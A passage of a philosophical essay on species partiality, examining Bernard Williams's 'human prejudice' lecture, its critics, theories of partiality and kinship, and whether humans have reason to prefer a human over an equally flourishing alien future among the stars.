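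Grau also doubts that this dispute settles anything about species. If some reasons don't depend on our motives, a reason for humans to care about humanity could be among them. This seems correct. Savulescu would have to show that rationality or sentience supplies such a reason and humanity does not, but Grau finds no specific argument for this in Savulescu's essay.

Singer was in an awkward position to make the same objection. He replied to Williams in *Peter Singer Under Fire* (2009), a volume of exchanges with his critics. According to a 2010 review of the volume in The New York Review of Books, Singer thought ethics required people to take up the point of view of the universe, but he was also drawn to the view that all reasons for action depend on desires. He could therefore call species loyalty wrong, but he could not say that everyone had a reason to give it up. He later moved towards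 a firmer position in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), where he and de Lazari-Radek defend what they call impartial rationalism, which makes impartiality a matter of reason and not only of what people want.

Williams's account of reasons also limits what he can claim for loyalty. Suppose a woman feels no loyalty to humanity as a whole and would not come to feel it however carefully she reflected. On his account, loyalty gives her no reason to prefer the human future. It can give a reason only to people who feel it or could reason their way to it, so it cannot support a requirement on every human being.

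### The observer who feels everything

Many utilitarians explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows about every experience in the world and gives them all equal weight. Roderick Firth described one version in 1952 as omniscient, disinterested and dispassionate, "but otherwise normal". The observer Williams discusses is benevolent and wants as little suffering as possible. Ordinary sympathy weakens with distance, whether of space, family, nation or species, and utilitarians use the observer to correct for this.

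Williams complains that the observer is a poor guide to action. The observer would see all the suffering that animals inflict on one another, and Williams finds it crazy to think that humans should therefore police nature. Some philosophers are less troubled by that idea. Grau quotes Jeff McMahan, who in 2010 was inclined to accept that we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species.

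Most of the replies address Williams's complaint about what the observer would feel. Someone who felt all the suffering on Earth as vividly as her own, even for a few seconds, would find it an unendurable nightmare. Williams thinks that if she acted on it, she would annihilate the planet. He concludes that our inability to care equally about all suffering is "a condition of our existence and our sanity" rather than a prejudice.

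Singer and Savulescu both reply that Williams has described a negative utilitarian, who wants only to reduce suffering. Singer counts pleasures and satisfactions too, and thinks that if the observer also took these in, only an extreme pessimist would expect it to want the planet destroyed. Suppose that eight billion people each have one miserable hour today and ten happy ones. The observer would then find eighty billion happy hours and only eight billion miserable ones, so it would have no reason to destroy the planet.

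Grau answers that Williams chose the simplest kind of observer because his point applied to every kind. An observer who resembled us in any way would suffer so much that the pleasures would be little consolation. Grau compares this to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha tells Ivan he would not create a world of happy people if it required torturing one small child to death.

Singer's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. An overwhelmed observer's wishes are poor evidence of what is good. A nurse who felt the pain of every patient in a large hospital might do anything to make it stop, but that would not show that her patients' lives were not worth living. Alyosha's refusal may show that happiness for many cannot make up for the torture of one child. That is an objection to adding up welfare, and it would apply equally if the child and the happy people were aliens.

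Part of Williams's complaint survives, though. Utilitarians present the observer as an extension of sympathy we already have. If nobody could feel sympathy on that scale and stay sane, the observer is a method of calculation, and those who use it need another argument for counting everyone equally. Singer has one, which he took from his teacher R. M. Hare. As The New York Review of Books explains it, to say that someone morally ought to do something is to want it done in all similar cases, including those in which one is in the position of anyone affected. A person choosing between the two futures would have to imagine living each human life and each alien life. If the lives were equally good, she would end up with no preference, and she would not have to feel everything at once. But Hare did not think that reason requires anyone to make moral judgements, so this argument does not apply to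 someone who asks only which future to prefer out of loyalty.

### Three kinds of visitor

Williams then imagines visitors who are intelligent, technologically advanced and able to communicate with us.

Alien visitors might propose to eat us. Robert Nozick argued that if humans may eat animals because animals are less intelligent, then aliens who are as far above us as we are above animals may eat humans. Williams isn't sure this works, because a meat-eater may care about how much an animal understands, not how far it falls below her. In any case, he thinks it would be quite crazy to debate the visitors' rights. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. Williams thinks films about alien invasions are ethically easy because the humans in them are fighting for their lives.

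Williams also imagines visitors who are kind but revolting. Their faces seethe with what look like worms, and they want to live with us, "rather closely". Some philosophers would remind us that kindness matters morally and ugliness does not. Williams asks what we should make of the visitors' proposal if their peaceful aim is to make the world more disgusting, as we would put it, and we could never get used to it.

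The hardest case involves alien visitors who are reasonably good-looking, benevolent and fair. They have run peaceful societies far more successfully than humans have, and they have learned that too much species pride or cultural independence leads to trouble. They will therefore painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, as far as necessary, of some of our culture. Some humans, whom Williams calls collaborators, would go along with the visitors, and he expects to find utilitarians among them. Others would resist, organizing under banners such as "Defend humanity".

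Williams asks what ethical idea the resisters are appealing to, and compares them to Basque separatists. The ethical concept in the separatists' case is loyalty to one's own people, not "Basque" itself, and the resisters rely in the same way on loyalty to, or identity with, their species. His main point is that "this is an ethical concept we already have". We act on it whenever we help people simply because they are human. We never have to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can be moved by loyalty to *its* species. The idea is agent-relative, since an alien with the same loyalty would favour aliens.

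He then turns to the collaborators, who may rely on principles that any rational being could share. Those principles might recommend only a non-aggression pact if the two species were too different to live together. But those principles might also require humans to give up their prejudices. Far-sighted aliens could even conclude that human prejudices are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator who drew back at this point could not be sure she wasn't giving in to another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

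Singer answers, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would see no alternative to removing humanity. But if removing humanity really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would reject what he calls the tribal instinct to resist. Savulescu says that self-interest could justify resistance even if it were morally wrong. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether a universal morality could justify resistance.

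Singer would accept the removal of humanity only to prevent something much worse. Replacing humans with aliens who would make equally good use of the stars would not prevent anything much worse, and the deaths of everyone alive would be a terrible loss with no gain to offset it.

### What the resisters could say without mentioning species

All of Williams's visitors would do something to people who are already here, whereas in the equal-flourishing comparison nobody does anything to anyone, at least when neither civilization exists yet.

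| Case | What living humans would lose | A reason to object that does not mention species |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who would eat us | Their lives | Self-defence |
| Kind but revolting neighbours | Surroundings they can bear | People should have a say in how they live |
| Benevolent managers | Convictions and parts of their culture | Nobody should alter people's minds without their consent |
| Aliens who would remove humanity | Their lives and everything they have built | The right not to be killed |
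| Equally flourishing aliens who settle empty stars | Nothing | None |

We can vary the managers' case to see which reason explains our reaction. Suppose the managers are humans from one unusually peaceful country who plan to remove the troublesome convictions and customs of everyone else. Most people would probably still side with the resisters, although everyone involved belongs to the same species. Or suppose the managers are humans who plan to do the same to a quarrelsome alien people. Many of us would sympathize with the aliens. In both versions we sympathize with those about to lose their way of life, so the original case is weak evidence that loyalty to the species moves us.

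Williams notices a similar pattern in politics, where many critically minded people oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans who face his alien managers are a subordinate group, and some of the appeal of "Defend humanity" may come from that. If two civilizations would flourish equally in empty star systems, neither is subordinate to the other, so sympathy for the weaker side cannot support a preference for the human one.

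The argument transfers better if we take the conflict out of the Basque comparison. In one possible future, people in the Basque Country still speak Basque five hundred years from now. In another, many families have freely made choices that leave everyone speaking Spanish, and they live just as well. A Basque man's hope that the language will last makes sense, even though nobody would be wronging him if it disappeared. Someone who wants humans to have the thousand stars has the same kind of hope. So Williams's concept applies to the equal-flourishing comparison, but the threats in his stories no longer help to justify acting on it. A defender would need other support, such as G. A. Cohen's case for keeping valuable things that already exist.

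### Which idea of a human being?

Savulescu objects most often that species is an arbitrary category. He says that being human means having a certain chromosomal structure or being able to interbreed, and that neither has any moral significance in itself. He imagines us discovering that half of all humans are based on silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be much bothered, and he concludes that species cannot be what matters to us.

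Grau accepts the reaction but not the conclusion. He says the concept of a human that matters in ethics is the ordinary one, which people had long before anyone knew about genes. It picks out a kind of creature to which we belong, and it has values built into it. The silicon people would be human in this sense, whatever biologists called them. Patrone (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*. She contrasts writers who judge human enhancement in terms of rights, duties, benefits and harms with those who also ask what it means to be human, and thinks the wider approach has resources that Williams's critics overlook.

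Cora Diamond offers evidence that the ordinary concept of a human being affects how we act. She pointed out in 1978 that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no rationality or self-awareness, so we can't be refraining out of respect for capacities it still has. Savulescu cites practices that seem to show the opposite, such as doctors disconnecting the feeding tubes of patients in a persistent vegetative state, and infers that what we really value is being a person. Grau doubts that removing a tube shows that nobody values the patient's life. Together, these practices suggest that people care both about capacities and about whether someone is human. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, rejects the idea that membership of the species, or a share in the human form of life, gives every human a higher moral status than any animal. In a passage that Grau quotes, McMahan admits that it is hard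 to justify our customs about eating and funerals on views like his, and asks whether this counts against the theory or against the customs.

Diamond also thinks that Singer and McMahan, among others, misunderstand Williams's lecture, which she connects with his criticisms of moral theory. The text of the lecture supports her on at least one point. McMahan, in *Bernard Williams*, a reminiscence of his old supervisor, took the lecture to be a defence of harming and killing animals, and found it "a profound disappointment". But Williams says that opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies towards animals, and that only their framework is mistaken. He was denying that human concerns need approval from some standpoint outside human life. On this reading, he was not offering loyalty as a principle for working out whom we may eat, and there is no reason to expect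 that we can use it to work out whether the future should be human.

Appealing to the ordinary concept of a human being answers the point about chromosomes, but it creates difficulties for anyone who wants to use that concept to favour humans over aliens. Race is also an ordinary concept that people had before genetics, and it too has had values built into it, most of them ugly, so being unscientific doesn't make a category respectable. Also, if silicon people count as human because they have always shared our lives, aliens who shared our lives for long enough might come to count too. Sophie-Grace Chappell, discussing a similar example, prefers to say that we would have accepted a second species as persons. Grau doesn't think much depends on which description we choose, but the difference matters a good deal for the choice between humans and aliens, because on Chappell's description our attachment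 already extends beyond our own species.

### When is a loyalty worth having?

Williams shows that the idea of an ethical concept that appeals to species membership is "entirely coherent". We understand what the resisters mean by "Defend humanity", and we can imagine people organizing their lives around it. But loyalty to one's race or sex is coherent too. Williams allows that people may argue about the merits of any such loyalty. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* raises the next question of how to tell the acceptable loyalties from the unacceptable ones.

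He grants that group loyalties can energize people and give them the sense of a life with "a rich and particular character", which he contrasts with the life of a utilitarian who goes round turning the taps of benevolence on and off. But he also notes the coercive rhetoric, lies about differences and violence that often come with these loyalties. The benefits he lists go to people who feel the loyalty during their own lives. A woman alive today can feel part of humanity and draw strength from it whichever civilization settles the thousand stars long after her death. So these benefits may be a reason to be glad of the feeling, but they do not justify preferring that humans settle the stars.

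The philosophers who defend Williams make modest claims. Patrone concludes that there is nothing *obviously* wrong with being a speciesist. Grau, who finds the moral arguments for vegetarianism compelling, holds that being human can count morally, but does not try to say when or how much. He also allows that a non-human animal could sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's. Someone could accept everything he says and still choose the alien future.

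Kieran Setiya's *Humanism* (2019) makes the bolder claim that we have a reason to care about our fellow humans that does not extend to other animals, and that humans hold rights against us that no other animal has. He wants a view that respects the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities, whom personism tends to rank lower. But he compares humans with other animals, so a reader could agree with him about a disabled child and a dog and still think that an alien who can argue and keep promises has as strong a claim on us as any human.

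McMahan grants for the sake of argument that belonging to the same species is a significant relationship, but says it would strengthen our reasons to help one another much more than it would weaken our reasons not to harm outsiders. He also says it would be much weaker than the tie between parent and child. To answer him, a defender of the human future has to say what makes a relationship worth favouring, and show that human beings have such a relationship with one another and that members of a race, as such, do not. Savulescu himself later worked on an account of partiality towards humanity with Jonathan Pugh and Guy Kahane, and they tested it with cases of rescue from burning buildings.

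## Is humanity more like a family, a nation or a race?

### The brother on the pier

Two strangers are drowning on the left side of a pier and one person on the right, and you have time to reach only one side. Normally you would have to save the two. But if the person on the right is your brother, most people think you may save him instead. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, use this case to illustrate reasons of partiality, which depend on an attachment and would disappear with it.

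They then change the example. Suppose the person on the right is a stranger who happens to share your race or your sex, while the two on the left do not. Pointing this out would not justify leaving the two to drown. So anyone who thinks that people may favour members of their own group has to explain why this is true of some groups and not others. Pugh and colleagues call this the discriminatory partiality objection. Against a preference for humans it runs as follows:

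1. If belonging to the same group as someone is enough to justify favouring them, then belonging to the same race is enough.
2. Belonging to the same race is not enough.
3. So belonging to the same group is not enough, even when the group is the human species.

This does not rule out partiality towards humans. But a defender has to find some tie, beyond shared membership in a group, that you have with your brother and with other human beings but don't have with people merely because they share your race.

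In a 1983 review of Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* for The New York Times Book Review, Robert Nozick admitted that it is hard to explain why being human should have moral weight. He thought little followed from this, since hardly anyone had tried to work out a theory. He suggested that being human might command special respect only from other humans, under a general principle that members of any species may give their fellows extra weight. If lions were moral agents, nobody could criticize them for putting other lions first. The principle is even-handed, since it would also let aliens prefer aliens. But if we replace "species" with "race", we get an equally even-handed principle that almost everyone rejects. The lack of a theory therefore matters more than Nozick thought, because his suggestion needs one to explain why species can justify partiality if race cannot.

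### Singer's principle and the brother

Critics of speciesism might hope to settle the matter more quickly with Peter Singer's principle that we should give equal consideration to like interests. Shelly Kagan attacked Singer's argument in *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), and Jaquet's *What's Wrong with Speciesism* (2022) sets out the attack as a dilemma about the word "like".

If two interests are alike when they matter equally to the well-being of those who have them, Singer's principle conflicts with two common beliefs. Many people think an innocent prisoner's suffering should count for more than that of an equally miserable prisoner who is justly punished for a horrible crime. Nearly everyone thinks parents owe more to their own child than to a stranger with the same needs. The principle would also forbid you to save your brother. If two interests are instead alike only when they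 match in every morally relevant respect, the principle is hard to deny, but we can no longer use it to decide whether species is a relevant respect. Singer then has to assume what he set out to prove.

Singer replied in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016). According to Jaquet, Singer meant interests that matter equally to well-being, and he argued that his principle still allows us to punish the guilty because punishment deters crime. Jaquet thinks this doesn't answer Kagan, who was asking how much a guilty person's suffering matters, not whether to punish him. Jaquet is a utilitarian and still suspects that Singer's principle is true, but he doesn't think it can persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with Singer.

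He also considers a weaker principle, that everyone's equal interests matter equally in absolute terms, though a father may still owe his daughter special consideration. But this principle is also compatible with "indexical speciesism", the view that humans have no higher moral status than anyone else but owe one another special consideration as members of the same species. Someone who grants that aliens matter as much as humans, and still wants humans to have the thousand stars, holds a view of this kind. Your brother and the two strangers also have equal moral status, and that doesn't settle whom you may save.

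### Is the tie only biological?

McMahan argues that species membership is morally more like race than like parenthood or membership of a culture. Most people think the tie between parent and child matters morally and membership of the animal kingdom doesn't. Most liberals think race is a pernicious basis for loyalty. Species membership isn't close or personal, as parenthood is, and it doesn't consist of shared values, as membership of a culture does, because some humans have cognitive disabilities too severe for them to share anyone's values. So McMahan bases the comparison with race on what remains, which is genealogy, genes or the capacity to interbreed.

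Parenthood is partly biological too, which might encourage people who think of humanity as a family. In a passage quoted in Grau (2015), *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, McMahan allows that if the purely biological part of parenthood matters, belonging to the same species may also matter, but he says it could hardly matter more than belonging to the same race.

Jaquet doubts that the biological part of parenthood matters at all. In one of his examples, Jim and Pam want a child but Jim is infertile, so he steals Sam's sperm and uses it to make Pam pregnant. Jim has special duties to the daughter, but Sam, her biological father, has none. Similarly, a mother with one biological child and one adopted child would be wrong to favour the first because of the biological tie. Parents have special duties because they took responsibility for a child and formed a bond with it. If this is right,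 common descent doesn't make humanity a family in the sense that matters, which is a group of people who have looked after one another.

Jaquet generalizes from cases like these to the principle that we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of beings who differ only in their biology. He quotes the philosopher James Rachels on *The Teacher from Mars*, a story by Eando Binder about a Martian whose pupils on Earth torment him. The teacher is as intelligent and sensitive as any human and has the same cares, so the pupils could cite only his different body to justify how they treat him.

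In *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* (2024), Jaquet adds an argument based on an image from Richard Dawkins. A man holds his father's hand, his father holds his own father's hand, and so on back to the last ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees. A similar chain leads from that ancestor to a living chimpanzee. Any point we chose as the start of humanity would be arbitrary, and Jaquet thinks that moral importance can't depend on an arbitrary choice. This argument works less well for aliens. No chain of parents and children connects us to a species that evolved on another planet, so the line between humans and aliens is sharp. But a sharp line can still be morally unimportant, like the line between people born on odd dates and people born on even ones.

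Grau gives McMahan the answer he gave Savulescu, that the concept of a human being is not just biological. People who argue against nationalism say, "But we are all human beings!" rather than that we all have the capacities needed for personhood. Kumar, in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, also argues that there are better ways to understand the relevance of species than McMahan allows, although his subject is when killing is permissible. Grau adds in a footnote that he doesn't think race is purely biological either, which weakens his case against McMahan's comparison.

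### What makes a tie worth favouring?

Philosophers who defend partiality disagree about what justifies it. Samuel Scheffler (1997) and Niko Kolodny (2003) argued that relationships do. On their view, you may favour your brother because your relationship with him is valuable for its own sake, not just because it makes you both happier. This justification extends to humanity only if being fellow humans is a relationship and not just a similarity. Two people can both have red hair without having any history together. The same is true of a white man in Norway and a white man in Argentina, so on this view race by itself doesn't justify partiality.

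Two citizens of a large country may never meet, but they live under the same laws and pay for the same schools. Humans in general have a weaker relationship of this kind, since they trade with one another and use one another's discoveries. But being human doesn't determine how much someone takes part in it. Islanders who have never had outside contact take almost no part, while aliens who had traded with us for centuries would take a large part.

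Simon Keller (*Partiality*, 2013) thinks this gets the source of the reason wrong. When you jump in after your brother, you do it for his sake, not for the sake of your relationship. On Keller's account, the reason comes from your brother's own value, and the relationship puts you in a position to respond to that value in a way that strangers need not. Since aliens in an equally flourishing civilization have value too, humans can have a special reason to help other humans only if common humanity, like brotherhood, affects how we should respond to someone's value. It's easy to see how brotherhood might do this, because you know your brother and he relies on you. If all you know about a stranger on another continent is that she is a human person, it is much less clear why her being human, and not just a person, would give you an extra reason to help her.

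John Cottingham proposed in 1986 that a partiality is justifiable if we can plausibly argue that all or most good plans for human flourishing must include it. Love of family and friends passes this test, because a life without it would be badly impoverished. Cottingham thought that partiality to one's race or sex fails, since the evidence suggests that people have more chance to flourish when they give it up. Pugh and colleagues object that this makes the wrongness of racism depend on whether it happens to reduce people's chances to flourish. If a racist society somehow gave its members better opportunities, Cottingham would have to approve of its racism. He could avoid this by showing that racist attitudes are inherently bad for the people who hold them, but that is much harder to establish.

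Partiality towards humanity passes Cottingham's test only if people would be worse off without favouring humans over outsiders of equal standing. Showing that good lives include concern for other human beings isn't enough, because someone can have plenty of that concern without ranking aliens lower. So far nobody has met any such outsiders, and people have flourished without ever acting on that preference.

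Humanity may be like a nation. In another passage that Grau quotes, McMahan says that a nation gives many people security, belonging and self-esteem. He thinks the human species can't do the same, because being human doesn't set us apart from anything. That would no longer be true in a galaxy with several civilizations, where "human" would distinguish people as "Canadian" does now, and they might take pride in it.

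They might also acquire the vices of nationalism. In *The ethics of killing*, McMahan observes that national solidarity can lead people to do as much for one another as impartial morality demands, or more. In his later article, he adds that it also leads people to denigrate members of other nations and sometimes dehumanize them. He thinks partiality towards our species already harms animals in a similar way, and that this harm far outweighs the benefit to vulnerable humans. Whether favouring humans over aliens would pass Cottingham's test would depend on which of these effects was stronger.

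In 1997, Thomas Hurka defended national partiality by appealing to shared history. He argued that people who have produced good together have a reason to favour one another that outsiders don't have. Citizens who spent decades building a public health service have such a history, but gang members who spent decades robbing people don't, however close they feel. For this argument to justify favouring humans, humanity must have done something good as a group, and the humans we favour must have had some part in it.

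The eradication of smallpox is a good candidate for a shared human history of producing good. Health workers from many countries took part, including Americans and Soviets during the Cold War. But humans have also spent much of their history enslaving and killing one another, and it's hard to say how much good a group must do before its past counts in its favour. Hurka's account does deal well with race. White people have never done anything together as white people except exclude others. Black Americans who organized against segregation did share a history of producing good, and this may justify some partiality among them, but because of what they did, not their colour.

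Hurka's approach can also support preferring a human future even if the aliens' history contains as much good as ours, because humans took part only in ours. Similarly, you may admire another couple's marriage and still care more about your own.

### Two people in a burning building

Pugh and colleagues return to Williams's burning building and ask whether we would still send all the help we can if we heard that the humans inside were permanently unconscious. They think we wouldn't, and conclude that we are responding to persons in the original case. They use two more cases to distinguish being a person from being human.

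In one thought experiment, a permanently unconscious human is trapped in one room and a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person is in another. You can save only one. Its proponents think you are obliged to save the alien. The obligation comes from the alien's own value, they argue, not from your loyalty to a group of persons that includes you both.

Kagan similarly argued, in a lecture reported by the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, that nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species. He concluded that most people who seem to be speciesists are really personists. He suggested that their view may be "modal personism", which also counts beings who could have been persons, though he wasn't confident that it could be defended. Doran Smolkin's *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism* defends what Smolkin takes to be the best version of modal personism,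 but objects to Kagan's argument that most people aren't speciesists.

Some philosophers would say that the unconscious human has the same status as the rest of us because he belongs to a kind of being that normally reasons. McMahan answers with a story about original sin. Suppose all humans are born sinful and deserve Hell unless Jesus saves them, but God creates one woman without sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. A just God would judge her by what she is like, not by what is typical of her kind. Even if McMahan is wrong, the appeal to kinds gives no reason to favor humans over aliens, who also belong to a kind that normally reasons.

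In the other case that Pugh and colleagues describe, the human is a person too, and again you can save only the human or the benevolent alien. They find it at least plausible that you may choose the human. They infer that your reason must come from your relationship to the human, since the human and the alien have equal capacities.

That inference is too quick, because even an act consequentialist permits either choice when the results are equally good. To show partiality, the example has to rule out a mere permission to break a tie. If a rescuer can save only one of two strangers and picks the white one because he is white, the result is no worse than the alternative, but most of us would still condemn the choice. If picking the human because she is human seems innocent, we are treating species differently from race even when the numbers are equal.

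Favouring someone "because she's human" may seem more acceptable than favouring someone "because he's white" only because people have had a long time to listen to the victims of racism and have never heard a complaint from an alien. Someone who grew up with alien neighbours might find both reasons equally ugly.

### A history that only humans share

Pugh and colleagues don't think species membership has value in itself. They suggest that humans may favour one another because they share a biological and cultural history with all other humans and with nobody else. Chimpanzees share the older parts of our biological history, but not the part in which our ancestors developed the capacities that set us apart from other animals. The aliens have equally valuable capacities, but developed them in a different history.

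This gives an answer to the discriminatory partiality objection. People of every race inherited language and reasoning from the same distant ancestors, so a white rescuer shares this history with a Black stranger as fully as with another white person.

Shared human history resembles the ground Hurka gives for partiality among citizens, but it is weaker. Citizens who built a health service did it together, whereas nobody alive today helped to develop language. Two strangers who learn that they had the same great-great-grandmother share a history in much the same way, and few people would think this entitles either to much favour from the other. Defenders can strengthen the tie by emphasizing culture, since living people do add to the knowledge and art that others use. But then the tie depends on who has contributed and joined in, and that may not be all and only humans. Neanderthals had children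 with our ancestors and probably had some of the same capacities. If a group had survived, they would share much of the history that is supposed to be ours alone.

Jaquet (2024) raises a different difficulty. He calls a defence of speciesism direct if it appeals to species membership itself, and indirect if it appeals to something correlated with species membership. An appeal to shared history is indirect. Jaquet argues that all indirect defences fail because a feature can justify discrimination only on the basis of that feature.

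His example is a planet with two races of aliens: the hairy, who are all happy, and the bald, who are all wretched. Rick, who is bald, thinks that the interests of sad people count for more, so he treats bald aliens better. He is not a racist, because he is responding to their sadness. A neighbour who favoured the bald for their baldness would be a racist, even if he helped the same people and mentioned their sadness when asked why. In a variation, hair is at first a rough guide to happiness. Then a parasite makes most of the hairy aliens sick and as unhappy as the bald. Rick immediately stops using hair to judge who needs help, which shows that he never cared about race.

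The same test applies to people who appeal to shared history. Suppose explorers find a planet whose inhabitants look like us and could have children with us, although they share no ancestor with us. Suppose there is also an alien people who look like crabs and have lived and worked with humans for ten thousand years. If shared history is what matters, we have more reason to favour the crab-like aliens. Anyone who would still favour the human lookalikes is responding to species and using history as an excuse.

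Jaquet admits that his argument doesn't refute someone who sides with the crabs. It shows that shared history can't justify favouring humans *as humans*, but leaves open whether it can justify favouring those who share that history. To people who would replace species with a related feature, he also replies that our feeling that humans matter more is a response to species. If species is morally irrelevant, the feeling is no evidence that the related feature matters. He is writing about animals, but the point also applies to the burning building. If we favour the human because she is human, our preference doesn't support a theory about shared history. Support for that theory has to come from cases like the one with the crabs, where shared history and shared species don't coincide.

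### How weak the tie is

Pugh and colleagues think that shared history gives humans at most a very weak reason to favour one another. In their view, this reason applies only after we have met our duties to other persons, and perhaps no amount of it could outweigh those duties. They quote McMahan, who thinks that shared species membership, if it mattered at all, would justify doing only "marginally more" for members than for non-members.

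The partiality for humanity that Pugh and colleagues sketch is much weaker than ordinary partiality, as the pier case shows. If your brother is on the right and two strangers are on the left, you may save your brother. But if a human stranger is on the right and two alien persons are on the left, on their view you must save the aliens. Partiality for humanity can settle the choice between one human and one alien, but a second alien outweighs it.

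They have doubts even about this much. They were writing about human enhancement and asked whether opponents of radical changes to human nature could defend it because it is *ours* rather than because it is especially good. They tentatively call this the most promising way to develop Williams's thought, but describe their account as a brief sketch that needs further defence. They find it telling that both Cottingham and Scheffler are sceptical about partiality for humanity. They accept that, if no defence succeeds, this partiality may be an irrational bias on a par with racism.

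### Which comparison fits

The best comparison for humanity depends on what makes partiality reasonable in the first place.

| What justifies partiality | Humanity is most like | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological kinship alone | A race | Both are matters of ancestry and genes |
| A relationship valuable for its own sake (Scheffler, Kolodny) | A very loose nation | Most members never meet, but many depend on common practices |
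| The value of an individual to whom one stands in a special relationship (Keller) | A race, unless common humanity changes how we can respond to a stranger | Members don't know one another as relatives do |
| A place in a flourishing life (Cottingham) | A nation | Loyalty could bring belonging, and contempt for outsiders |
| Having produced good together (Hurka) | A nation | Members have real joint achievements and a mixed record |
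| A common history in which our capacities developed (Pugh and colleagues) | A family of very distant cousins | Members inherited the history and did not make it |

None of these accounts supports comparing humanity to a close family, the comparison that people who prefer a human future find most attractive. The comparison with race fits if the tie between humans is only biological, and it may also fit on Keller's account. The comparison with a nation fits best where the tie depends on what people do together, and on those accounts people have a respectable reason to favour other humans. But nations can take in newcomers, so if humans and aliens built a civilization together, the reason for favouring humans would gradually become a reason for favouring everyone who had helped to build it.

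A nation's history also connects people who have already lived and acted. The trillion humans who might settle the thousand stars have not yet done anything with us, and whether they will share our history depends on which parts of it they preserve.

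## Can partiality reach distant descendants who may not resemble us?

A woman who pulls her brother out of the water is helping someone she has known for decades. If she also wants humans to have the thousand stars, she is siding with people who don't exist yet and whom she will never meet. People can, to some extent, be partial to someone they haven't met, as when a couple paints a nursery for a child they haven't conceived. But the couple expects to know that child and be responsible for it, whereas nobody alive today will know or look after anyone born a million years from now.

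We can't say which people we would be loyal to. Who is born depends on which couples meet and when they conceive, so almost any large decision changes who will exist, which creates what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A new railway, for example, changes where people live and whom they marry, and a few centuries later there may be nobody alive who would have existed without it. Loyalty to distant descendants therefore has to be loyalty to whoever turns out to fill that role. A football supporter has this kind of loyalty when she hopes her club will still be winning in fifty years, with no particular players in mind, but she needs some idea of what would make it the same club.

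### What makes someone a descendant?

Philosophers who write about extinction use the word "humanity" in many different ways, as Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’*, and they don't seem to agree on what it means. "Descendant" is no clearer. It can mean someone who has inherited our genes, our values, or our culture, such as our languages, science and stories. It can also mean someone at the end of an unbroken chain of upbringing, in which each generation raised the next.

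In ordinary families, biological descent usually comes with shared traditions and relationships, but it can occur without them. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard quote a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation of humans dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species survives, but there are no traditions and no relationships between parents and children. The table compares this case with others.

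| Case | Genes | Upbringing | Culture | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick's generations, which never meet | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alien orphans adopted by human families | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Aliens who find Earth's libraries after humans have died out, and live by what they read | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Humans after a million years of gradual change | Yes | Yes | Traces | Perhaps none |

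Many people would feel closer to the adopted orphans than to Frick's generations. This is a problem for anyone who wants a reason to favour humans as such, because genetic descent is the only tie to us that aliens would reliably lack. They could acquire our culture and values, and could even join the chain in which each generation raises the next.

### How quickly blood thins

A child gets half of her genes from each parent and, on average, a quarter from each grandparent. After *g* generations, an ancestor's expected share of a descendant's genome is 1/2<sup>*g*</sup>. Suppose a stranger's welfare has a weight of 1, a mother may give her child's welfare a weight of 101, and the extra 100 shrinks for later descendants in proportion to the inherited share.

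| Generations | Years, at 30 per generation | Expected share of the genome | Weight of the descendant's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 101 |
| 2 | 60 | 25% | 51 |
| 5 | 150 | 3.1% | 7.25 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.098% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 600 | 0.0001% | 1.0002 |

After ten generations the share is below 0.1%, and after twenty the descendant counts for almost exactly as much as a stranger. The share is an average along a single line of descent. DNA passes down in long pieces, so many people inherit none from a given ancestor ten generations back. Others descend from the same ancestor along several lines, which increases their share, but not by enough to matter. In a stable population of eight billion, an average person's total contribution stays at about one genome's worth. Once everyone is descended from her, each person gets, on average, about one part in eight billion of their DNA from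 her.

All humans have nearly the same DNA, so a distant descendant will still be much more like us genetically than any alien, unless people redesign their genomes. But this similarity is not a tie of descent, because a stranger with no children would be equally similar to that descendant.

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener imagines that half of humanity descends from perfectly human-like aliens who arrived on Earth long ago. He uses the case to show that we owe considerable concern even to people completely unrelated to us. If you learned tomorrow that your neighbour belonged to the other half, you would have no good reason to care less about her, and a political party that wanted to favour the native half would look racist.

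### Can a whole generation have kin?

Kinship may do better if we stop thinking about single ancestors. The idea comes from a debate in economics about how much future benefits should count. Economists often use a formula from Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the rate at which we discount future consumption, *g* is the growth rate of consumption (no longer a number of generations), and *η* measures how much we dislike inequality between earlier and later people. The remaining term, *δ*, is the rate of pure time preference, at which we give people's welfare less weight merely because they live later. William Nordhaus set it at 1.5% a year in his work on climate change, while Nicholas Stern allowed only 0.1%, to cover the risk that humanity dies out.

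Most philosophers think *δ* should be zero, since being born later doesn't make anyone's suffering matter less. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, replies that he cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking that they have a lower moral status. Similarly, we might care more about our children's generation than about later ones because we are more closely related to it. He calls this discounting for kinship, and uses "kinship" to mean whatever justifies partiality in family relationships, biological or not.

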